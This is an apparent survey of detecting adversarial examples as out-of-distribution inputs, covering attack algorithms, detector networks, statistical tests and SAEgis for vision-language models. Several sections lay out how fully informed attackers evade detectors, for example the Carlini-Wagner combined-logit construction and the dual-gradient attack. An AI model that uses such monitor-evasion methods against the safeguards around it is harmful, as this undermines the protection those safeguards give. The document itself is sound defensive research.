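# Detecting adversarial inputs as out-of-distribution anomalies

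## Adversarial images, the idea that they are improbable, and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning system mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In the usual illustration, pixel changes too small to see make an image-recognition program label a photograph of a vehicle as an ostrich. Some defences try to make the program label the altered image correctly. The others, the subject here, leave the program alone and add a detector, which is a rule or a second program that accepts each input or flags it as adversarial. From 2016 on, many groups built detectors on the premise that adversarial images, however ordinary they look, are statistically unlike natural images, meaning images that nobody made to fool the program.

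The programs in question are classifiers, functions that assign an input one label from a fixed list, and nearly all of them are neural networks. An image $x$ enters the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel for colour. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The final layer produces one number per class, the logits $Z(x)$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

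$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

The label is the class with the largest probability.

### Pockets, straight lines and tilted boundaries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to find adversarial images for deep networks. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network assign $l$ to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They succeeded for every image they tried. They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

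So a network that is right about nearly all test images is wrong about some image very close to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these adversarial images, which they called low-probability "pockets", are so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a toy classifier that labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and gets every rational number wrong. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are mislabelled numbers arbitrarily close to every number drawn. The analogy does not explain why a trained network would behave this way, and Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how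 often the pockets occur.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that near-linearity is enough to explain adversarial images, without any such strangeness. A linear classifier scores an image by its dot product with a weight vector $w$ of $n$ entries. If every pixel changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. Because $n$ runs to hundreds or thousands, this total can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small. The paper argued that deep networks behave similarly because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. One step of this kind with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images with an average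 confidence of 97.6%.

They also had direct evidence against the pocket explanation. When they moved an image along the adversarial direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide, unbroken range. Different networks also often give the same wrong label to the same adversarial image, which would be unlikely if each network had its own scattered pockets.

Tanay and Griffin were not convinced by the linear account either. They pointed out that the score of the unaltered image also grows with $n$, so the change in score caused by the perturbation stays the same size relative to it. When they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier was as visible as before. They also constructed two classes of image on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is noise, and the other half is black in one class and white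 in the other. To cross the boundary, one has to turn the black half white, and a person would then change the label too.

Later measurements partly support the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more of the network's linear pieces than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the literal claim that the network is exactly linear around each image. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the wrong class's logit along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, and a one-step attack needs only approximate linearity.

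Tanay and Griffin's proposal starts from the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region of input space near which natural data are assumed to lie. If the data are points on a sheet of paper, the classifier's boundary is like a board that cuts through the paper along a line. When the board is upright, a point one centimetre from the line is one centimetre from the board. If the board is tilted about that line until it almost lies on the paper, every point keeps its label, so accuracy does not fall. But the board is now very close to the points, and a tiny step off the paper crosses it.

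They worked this out exactly for linear classifiers. Suppose the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, and the boundary tilts along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of the way to a right angle. Only 0.2% of the data change label, but by the same formulas, the typical distance from the data to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth. They produced the effect with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier. With too little regularisation (the penalty that discourages overfitting), the boundary tilted along directions of low variance, and the adversarial perturbations came to look like the fine, meaningless noise that fools deep networks. They hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same tilt.

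### From a picture to a detector

If adversarial images sit in low-probability pockets, a defender can estimate how probable each input is and reject the improbable ones. If the boundary has tilted, the attacker's smallest successful step leads off the manifold, along directions in which natural images hardly vary, and a defender can measure movement in those directions. The linear account is less helpful to a defender, because it says a direction is dangerous when it aligns with the classifier's weights, and natural images may or may not vary along that direction. But Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that networks behave reasonably only on a "very thin manifold encompassing the training data", and designers of detectors took that remark as support.

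In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) explicitly argued that an adversarial change must push an image off the manifold. They reasoned that moving along the manifold can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, whereas an adversarial change leaves the content as it was. They offered this as an intuition and adopted it as a working assumption. It is only an assumption, because keeping the content fixed does not by itself force an image off the manifold. For example, a slightly thicker pen stroke or different slant leaves a 7 a 7, and those changes run along the manifold.

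Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial images must have a different distribution from training images. If the adversarial images of a class had the same distribution as its training images, the classifier would label them correctly, as it does the training images. It mislabels them, so the distributions differ, and a statistical test with enough samples will find the difference.

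The conclusion that the distributions differ is sound, because the classifier mislabels few natural images and every successful adversarial one. But this argument separates them by whether the classifier's label is correct, and a defender who could compute that would not need a detector. It takes experiments to find out whether the difference also appears in something the defender can compute from a realistic number of images. Grosse and colleagues granted that the number of images needed might be infinite, and tested whether a small number would be enough.

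### Three things "out-of-distribution" can mean

"Out-of-distribution" stands for three different claims in this literature, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Calling adversarial images out-of-distribution can mean that they are improbable, in the sense that the distribution of natural images has low density at them. Whether this is true doesn't depend on any detector. It is hard to check because we don't know the density of natural images and can only estimate it by fitting models to samples.

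It can also mean that some fixed statistic, a number computed from the image or from the network's response to it, differs between natural images and those produced by current attacks. Anyone with a dataset and an attack program can test that, and most of the early papers did. Finding such a difference does not show that adversarial images have low density, however. A batch of a hundred 7s is easy to tell from a random batch of MNIST digits, though every 7 is an ordinary digit. An attack can also leave a recognizable texture. The one-step attack described above changes almost every pixel by the same amount, and a detector could pick up that texture without capturing anything general about natural images.

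Security requires a single statistic, fixed in advance, that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones under any later attack, even when the attacker knows the statistic and optimises against it. This is a stronger requirement than detecting one given attack, for which someone can probably find a statistic that works. A good estimate of the image density would meet the stronger requirement if every misclassified image within the attacker's reach were improbable, but the defender may lack such an estimate, and some of those images may be probable.

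The idea of optimising for probability is older than the detectors. Biggio and colleagues presented *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), their attack can include a density estimate that penalises sparsely populated regions, which keeps the search to inputs resembling real data. Their attacks on neural networks had little success without this term but were very successful with it when the attacker fully knew the classifier.

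### The attacks that the detectors faced

Four attacks recur in the experiments. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. With $J(x, y)$ for the network's loss on image $x$ with true label $y$, it computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

which moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one gradient and makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works.

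Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times with a small step size $\alpha$. After each step they clipped the image so that no pixel strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value:

$$x'_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k, y))\big).$$

This is the basic iterative method. On 50,000 photographs, it found finer perturbations than the single-step attack and fooled the classifier more often, up to fairly large values of $\epsilon$. The attacker can stop at the first wrong label or continue well past the decision boundary, and this choice considerably affects how well some detectors work.

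The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), computes how each input pixel affects each network output. In the usual version, it then picks the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's output while lowering the others, alters them, and repeats until the label changes. On MNIST it reached the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

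The fourth is the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, and it became the standard test. To turn $x$ into an image $x'$ with the target label $t$, it uses gradient descent to solve

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'),$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The left-hand term keeps the image close to the original in L2 distance, the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. The term $\ell$ compares the target's logit with the largest of the others. It is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target, and it falls as the target's logit increases relative to the others.

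The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. If it is too small, the search stays so near the original that the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search reaches the wrong label but ends up further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. One image can therefore take up to 200,000 steps, compared with a single step for the fast gradient sign method.

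The parameter $\kappa$ controls confidence. The loss stops falling once the target's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by $\kappa$, so at $\kappa = 0$ the search ends at an image just across the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ moves the image further into the target class. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of 10 makes the target class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Images made with a large $\kappa$ are called high-confidence adversarial examples. They need more distortion, but they more often fool networks other than the one the attacker used to make them.

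The attack's success depends on using logits rather than probabilities in the loss. Near a natural image, the probability of a wrong class barely changes as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there for one probability-based loss, against $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial image. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end. An attack on a detector can have the same problem. An attacker can add the detector's score to the loss, but if the score varies over many orders of magnitude, gradient descent may fail and the detector will look stronger than it is.

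### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. Most of this literature distinguishes three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have its parameters. A fully informed attacker also has the parameters. The sources call these zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers; the last two terms come from Biggio and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge.

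Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied the scheme to the ten detectors in the first seven papers to propose any. Three of the ten train a second network to recognise adversarial images, three use principal component analysis (which re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variance), two apply other statistical tests, and two rely on randomisation or blurring. Carlini and Wagner wanted to know which of the reported differences are properties of adversarial images in general and which result only from the particular attacks researchers had used.

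They replaced the various attacks used in the original papers with their own 2016 attack and, as far as each detector allowed, ran it on two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks.

They simulated the unaware attacker by attacking the bare classifier and passing the images to the detector. For the fully informed attacker, they wrote a new loss function for each detector so that gradient descent would optimize for images that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. The partly informed attacker trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it, and hopes that the images also work on the original. They ran this test only where the unaware attack had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded, because in other cases the first two results already determine the outcome.

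A detector that can be evaded may still be worth having if evading it takes so much distortion that a person would notice, so they compared the attack's average L2 distance with and without the detector. The attack needed an average distance of 2.05 on an unprotected MNIST classifier and 0.169 on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.07 per pixel on MNIST and about 0.003 per colour value on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change is smaller than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so a detector could increase it several times over and the attack would still be invisible.

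### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To avoid picking a threshold, many papers plot one rate against the other for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

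A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose its ROC curve rises in a straight line from the origin to the point where it catches 90% of adversarial inputs at a 10% false positive rate, then continues in a straight line to the top right corner. Its AUC is 90%, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 9% of attacks.

Whether a false positive rate of even 1% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Say one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 natural ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching the other five attacks would barely change that. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications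 for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

The adversarial share of one in 10,000 is an assumption. During a sustained attack it could be one in ten, and the same detector would then raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones per million inputs. But a determined attacker can also try repeatedly, which makes a 95% detection rate less protective. If each adversarial image has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who can submit 14 of them has better than even odds that at least one does.

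## Networks trained to recognise adversarial images

An attack program can generate as many adversarial images as needed, so the most direct way to build a detector is to treat detection as a classification problem. The defender attacks their own training set, labels the originals "natural" and the altered copies "adversarial", and trains a network to tell them apart. The defender doesn't have to guess in advance which statistic distinguishes adversarial images, because the network is trained to find one. Three groups published versions of this idea in early 2017.

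### Three designs

The simplest detector is a separate network. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained an ordinary classifier on natural images and used the fast gradient sign method to make an adversarial copy of every training image. They labelled the originals 0 and the copies 1, shuffled them, and trained a second network to predict the label from the pixels. This second network doesn't use anything from inside the classifier, so a defender can put it in front of any existing system as a filter.

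Grosse and colleagues built detection into the classifier. Their test on batches of images could not identify which image in a batch was adversarial, so to detect single images they added an "outlier" class to a classifier of $N$ classes. They trained an initial model, attacked it on its training images, and then trained a new model on the original and adversarial images, labelling every adversarial image $N+1$. Each training batch was two-thirds natural and one-third adversarial. The resulting network either gives an input an ordinary label or flags it. Accuracy on natural MNIST digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network put about 0.5% of natural digits in the outlier class.

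The third design uses the classifier's hidden layers. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 91.3% accuracy and made one adversarial copy of each training image. They then froze the classifier's weights, so it labels natural images exactly as before. Next they trained a small subnetwork that takes the output of one hidden layer and returns a probability that the input is adversarial. For most attacks, attaching the subnetwork to a middle layer worked best. They noted that such a layer has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution.

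### What the detectors caught

Metzen and colleagues measured detection accuracy on a test set that was half natural and half adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. They used the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. For the first two, they varied the size of the perturbation. Detection was more than 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for every attack that pushed it below 10%. People could not see these changes. In the versions that limit the change per pixel, no colour value moved by more than 4 of its 256 levels.

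They repeated the experiment on photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution images. Accuracy was at least 85% in every case but one, where the detector did no better than chance. The images in that case seem to have contained a usable signal that training failed to find, because a detector they trained on a stronger setting of the same attack recognised them with 78% accuracy.

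Gong and colleagues reported more than 99% accuracy in recognising adversarial images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Grosse and colleagues' outlier class caught at least 99.78% of digits altered by the fast-gradient attack at every perturbation size they listed, and 83.76% of digits altered by the saliency-map attack. The network misclassified nearly all the other saliency-map images.

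The outlier class did much worse on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the classifier labels as malicious or harmless. Fast-gradient attacks fooled both the original and the retrained classifier about 92% of the time. The saliency-map attack also still worked, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app, up from 2.3.

### Adversarial images in general, or one algorithm's habits

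A detector that scores 99% on new images from the attack it was trained on has learned a real pattern, which could be a general property of adversarial images or a quirk of the program that generated them. Testing on the same attack cannot distinguish between the two.

Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on fast-gradient images with $\epsilon = 0.03$, then tested it at other values of $\epsilon$. The detector caught every image at 0.1 and 0.3 and 99.97% at 0.03, but only 0.3% at 0.01, where the attack is weaker. Detectors trained on fast-gradient images also failed on saliency-map images, and vice versa. Training on a mixture brought accuracy back above 99% on both. Gong and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversarial image to two unrelated datasets, since a network trained on CIFAR-10 does badly on SVHN, but a network trained on both can classify both.

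In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, detection transferred well between two attacks in only one direction. An MNIST model trained with only fast-gradient images in its outlier class detected 9.63% of saliency-map images and misclassified the rest. A model trained on saliency-map images detected 77% of fast-gradient images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 97% at $\epsilon = 0.275$. Training on saliency-map images also made the model assign some natural digits to the outlier class, mostly digits that it would have misclassified anyway. Grosse and colleagues suggested that saliency-map images lie between the natural classes, while fast-gradient images lie off to one side of all of them. This would explain the asymmetry, because a boundary that only has to separate a distant cluster need not pass close to the digits, where the saliency-map images are.

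On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues' detectors transferred from the iterative attack to the weaker one-step attack, but not the other way. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked fairly well on larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations failed on smaller ones. The pattern was not fully consistent, since detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly on CIFAR-10 but well on ImageNet photographs. The main weakness on ImageNet was transfer to an iterative attack that limits the L2 distance instead of the change per pixel. A detector trained on one-step images was 89% accurate on those images but only 66% accurate on this attack.

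They explained their success with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary account, in which adversarial images sit slightly off the data manifold in the direction of the boundary, and a detector can learn that direction. But an image has many possible adversarial perturbations, and they argued that a small detector can learn to recognise them only if the attack selects among them in a regular way. On this account, even if every adversarial image is off the manifold, whether a detector generalises depends on how consistently attacks select perturbations, which an attacker is free to vary.

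The same problem appears in recent work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Attackers can perturb an image so that such a model describes something else entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) proposes a detector called SAEgis. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a long list of features (here 32,768), only a few of which (here at most 64) may be active at once. The autoencoder trains on ordinary images, with no adversarial examples. The defender then runs 100 adversarial images and a larger clean set through the model, finds the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack, and flags any later image that activates too many of them. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, with a target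 false positive rate of 2%.

SAEgis still worked well when the kind of picture changed, for instance from everyday photographs to medical images. With features from three layers combined, precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial images flagged) mostly stayed above 90%. The precision of a simpler detector that compared raw activations fell to about 70%. SAEgis was less reliable when the attack changed. Features chosen with an older attack did much worse on two newer ones when the autoencoder was at the layer that passes visual information to the language model, but they still worked well at the first layer of the image encoder.

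The experiments also directly tested whether adversarial images are unfamiliar to the autoencoder, which was trained on ordinary images. If they were, it should reconstruct their activations less accurately, but the reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and adversarial images. By this measure, the 256 features do not appear to be detecting general unfamiliarity. All three attacks were developed on other models and transferred, and none included a term for evading SAEgis, so the figures are for an attacker unaware of the detector.

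### Attacking the detector as well

Gong and colleagues tried to fool their detector by taking images that already fooled the classifier and perturbing them again, this time using the detector's gradient. The detector still flagged every one. When they perturbed natural images in the same way, it flagged nearly all of those too, which they did not consider a problem because the aim was to block adversarial inputs. However, the detector may have learned to recognise the texture that gradient-sign steps leave behind. If so, a further gradient-sign step would add more of that texture, even if it was meant to evade detection. The experiment would then show that this attack is bad at evading this detector, but it would provide little evidence about other attacks.

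Metzen and colleagues found a better one. They modified the basic iterative method so that each step follows two gradients, one that raises the classifier's loss $J_{\text{cls}}$ on the true label and one that raises the detector's loss $J_{\text{det}}$ on the label "adversarial":

$$x'_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x'_k + \alpha\,[(1-\sigma)\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}})]\big).$$

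The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacker gives to fooling the detector. A pixel moves the full step $\alpha$ when the two gradients agree on its direction. If they disagree and $\sigma$ is below one half, the pixel still moves in the direction that hurts the classifier, but only by $(1-2\sigma)\alpha$. At $\sigma = 0.4$ that is a fifth of a full step, so most of the movement is in pixels where the same change helps fool both the classifier and the detector.

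Changing each colour value by at most one level out of 256, with $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to little better than chance. The detector was scored only on images that fooled the classifier, because an attacker who cares only about evading the detector can leave the image unchanged.

### One network with N + 1 classes

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors for their 2017 evaluation and trained them on images from their own attack. They first confirmed the earlier results on fast-gradient and saliency-map images, where Grosse's and Gong's detectors scored near 100% and Metzen's scored 99%.

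The two MNIST designs did nearly as well against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, with the attacker still unaware of the detector. Grosse's version caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits and gave half of the rest their correct label, and Gong's had 98% accuracy. Both also caught attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label after training only on attacks that accepted any wrong label. Neither group had claimed to defend CIFAR-10 against this attack, and catching 70% of adversarial images there meant flagging 40% of natural ones. Metzen's detector was hard to train. Carlini and Wagner tried various optimisers, settings and starting weights, and their best version caught 81% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 28%.

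On MNIST, a network can learn to recognise even a strong attack, as long as the attack is not designed to evade that network. A fully informed attacker needs no new method to evade Grosse's design, which gives the network an outlier class. The attacker can run the usual attack on the defended network with an ordinary digit as the target, because the network cannot label an image as both a 3 and an outlier.

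Gong's and Metzen's detectors have their own separate output, and Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier to get the same form. Let $Z_F(x)$ be the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's, positive when the detector flags the image. The combined function $G$ keeps the classifier's $N$ logits as they are and adds one more for the class "adversarial":

$$G_{N+1}(x) = M(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big),$$

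where $M(x)$ is the largest of the classifier's logits.

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 10. Class $N+1$ scores 15 when $Z_D = 0.5$, so $G$ assigns the image to that class, and 5 when $Z_D = -0.5$, so $G$ keeps the classifier's label. This relies on the largest logit being positive. If $G$ assigns an image to an ordinary class $t$, then the classifier labels it $t$ and the detector accepts it. The attacker can therefore apply the existing attack to $G$ as if it were a single network.

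The attack then works on whichever obstacle is in the way. While the classifier still prefers the true label, that label is the target's strongest rival and the search pushes it down. Once the classifier has switched to $t$ but the detector still objects, the strongest rival is class $N+1$, and its lead over the target is

$$(Z_D+1)\,Z_t - Z_t = Z_D\,Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is the classifier's logit for $t$. With $Z_t$ fixed, this lead shrinks in proportion to $Z_D$ and reaches zero exactly where the detector changes its verdict.

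The attack might well have failed if it had used the detector's probability instead of its logit, for the same reason that the original attack avoids the classifier's probabilities. The detector's probability is a sigmoid of $Z_D$, whose slope is about two billionths at $Z_D = 20$ and a quarter at the boundary, $Z_D = 0$. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search at $Z_D = 20$ would be about a hundred million times too large at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner built $G$ from logits to keep it mostly linear, so that one value of $c$ works throughout the search.

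With these attacks, the fully informed attacker succeeded every time against both MNIST designs. The average distortion rose from 2.05 without a defence to 2.26 (10%) for Grosse's and 2.31 (13%) for Gong's. On CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. Against Metzen's detector, the attack also produced images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. The larger distortion is still only about one brightness level per colour value, which is too small to see.

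The attack also worked without access to the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one copy of Grosse's defended network on each half, and attacked the first copy. The resulting images fooled the second copy 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. The same success rate on undefended networks required a distortion of 5.1. For Metzen's design, 84% of images that evaded one detector also evaded another trained on separate data, and raising the distortion by 28% increased this to 98%.

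These results suggest that the networks had learned where the attack tends to stop. The MNIST detectors recognised nearly every image that the attack produced when it did not have to evade them, yet images that they accepted lay only about a tenth further from the originals. The evasive images may still be improbable, because a detector is a neural network and can be wrong about an improbable image in the same way as the classifier. Carlini and Wagner, who ranked detector networks as the least effective of the schemes they examined, made a similar point when they wrote that if an image can fool one network, it is no surprise that an image can fool two. Grosse and colleagues accepted the result for their own design in a footnote, and added that optimisation-based attacks take more computation.

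Their paper also shows that a weak attack on the defended network is a poor test of the defence. The detection rates of 99.78% and 83.76% came from attacks computed on the network with the outlier class. Grosse and colleagues had given their attacker full access, and the later attack differed mainly in using a more thorough search.

### Training the detector on attacks against itself

If a detector fails because it was not trained on images made to evade it, one remedy is to add such images to its training set. Metzen and colleagues did this in the same 2017 paper. For every training batch, they generated new adversarial images against the current detector, with a random $\sigma$ for each attack. They had worried that the attack and the detector would keep adapting to each other without settling, but training stabilised in practice. The resulting detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every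 $\sigma$ they tried. That is clearly better than guessing, but if errors were equally common on natural and adversarial images, the detector would still wrongly flag nearly three natural images in ten. Carlini and Wagner evaluated the version without this extra training.

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained separate detector networks for CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, and attacked them with full knowledge of both classifier and detector. They used two existing attacks. One targets, at each step, only the network it has not yet fooled. The other takes orthogonal gradient steps, so that progress against one network does not undo progress against the other. Before hardening, the detectors had a perfect AUC against attacks on the classifier alone, but against these two attacks the average AUC was about 12% on CIFAR-10 and close to zero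 on the other datasets. An AUC near zero is worse than guessing, because it means the detector nearly always scored adversarial images as more natural than natural ones.

Further training the detectors on batches that were half natural images and half images from the orthogonal attack raised the average AUC to 98% or 99%. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of attacks that fooled both networks fell from 84–99%, depending on dataset and attack, to at most 2%. The classifier did not change, so its accuracy on natural images stayed the same, except for those the detector wrongly rejected.

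The true evasion rate is probably higher than the reported one, by an unknown amount. The main tests let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16/255. When Lapid and colleagues lowered this limit, the attacks generally worked better, and for some detectors they succeeded up to 17% of the time. An attacker allowed to make large changes can still make small ones, so the attacks at the full limit must have missed some images that would have evaded detection. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss now levelled off after a few steps, at values orders of magnitude higher than before. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that gradient descent was getting stuck. All of these attacks also limited the change per pixel, as the attacks in training had.

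*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) reported a more modest result from a related idea. Its detector starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label from images that fool the original. At test time, the detector flags an image if it gives little probability to the class the classifier chose. To make the training images harder, Vashagh and Razavi-Far added "activation signatures", which are up to 256 hidden-layer values per class that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. The training attack has to fool the classifier, mislead the detector, and bring these values close to those of a real member of the target class.

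The fully informed attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Under three such attacks, two of which were not used in training, the detector's AUC was between 79% and 81% on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of larger photographs). At a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector missed between 51% and 58% of the images that had fooled the classifier. Four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way missed 97% or more.

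The gain came from training on attacks against the detector, Metzen and colleagues' remedy of 2017, rather than from the signatures. Removing the signatures raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 83%, though the copy became less accurate on natural images. Removing the training on attacks against the detector cut the AUC to about 1%.

The protection also depended on how the attacker measured distance. An attack that limited the L2 distance to 3.0, which was not used in the detector's training, evaded it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 38% of the time on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allowed changes well beyond any in the training set. At STL-10's native size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2, so an attack limited to 3.0 would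 stay within the range of distances used in training.

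## Two-sample tests on batches of images

A basic two-sample test checks whether a batch of incoming images could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of natural images. It doesn't require adversarial images, whereas a detector network must be trained on them and may learn to recognize only the attack that produced them. The two-sample test evaluates the batch as a whole, so an alarm doesn't reveal which images caused it.

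Grosse and colleagues applied this method to adversarial images in the same 2017 paper that proposed the outlier class. They meant it more as a way to check whether adversarial images are distributed differently from natural ones than as a defence.

### Measuring the gap between two sets

The test needs a number for how different two sets are. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two images. Theirs was the Gaussian kernel,

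$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If natural images have distribution $P$ and incoming images have distribution $Q$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Given unlimited data, it would reveal any difference at all.

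Grosse and colleagues also measured the energy distance, which uses plain distances instead of similarities:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|x-x'\| - \mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|.$$

It too is zero only when the distributions match.

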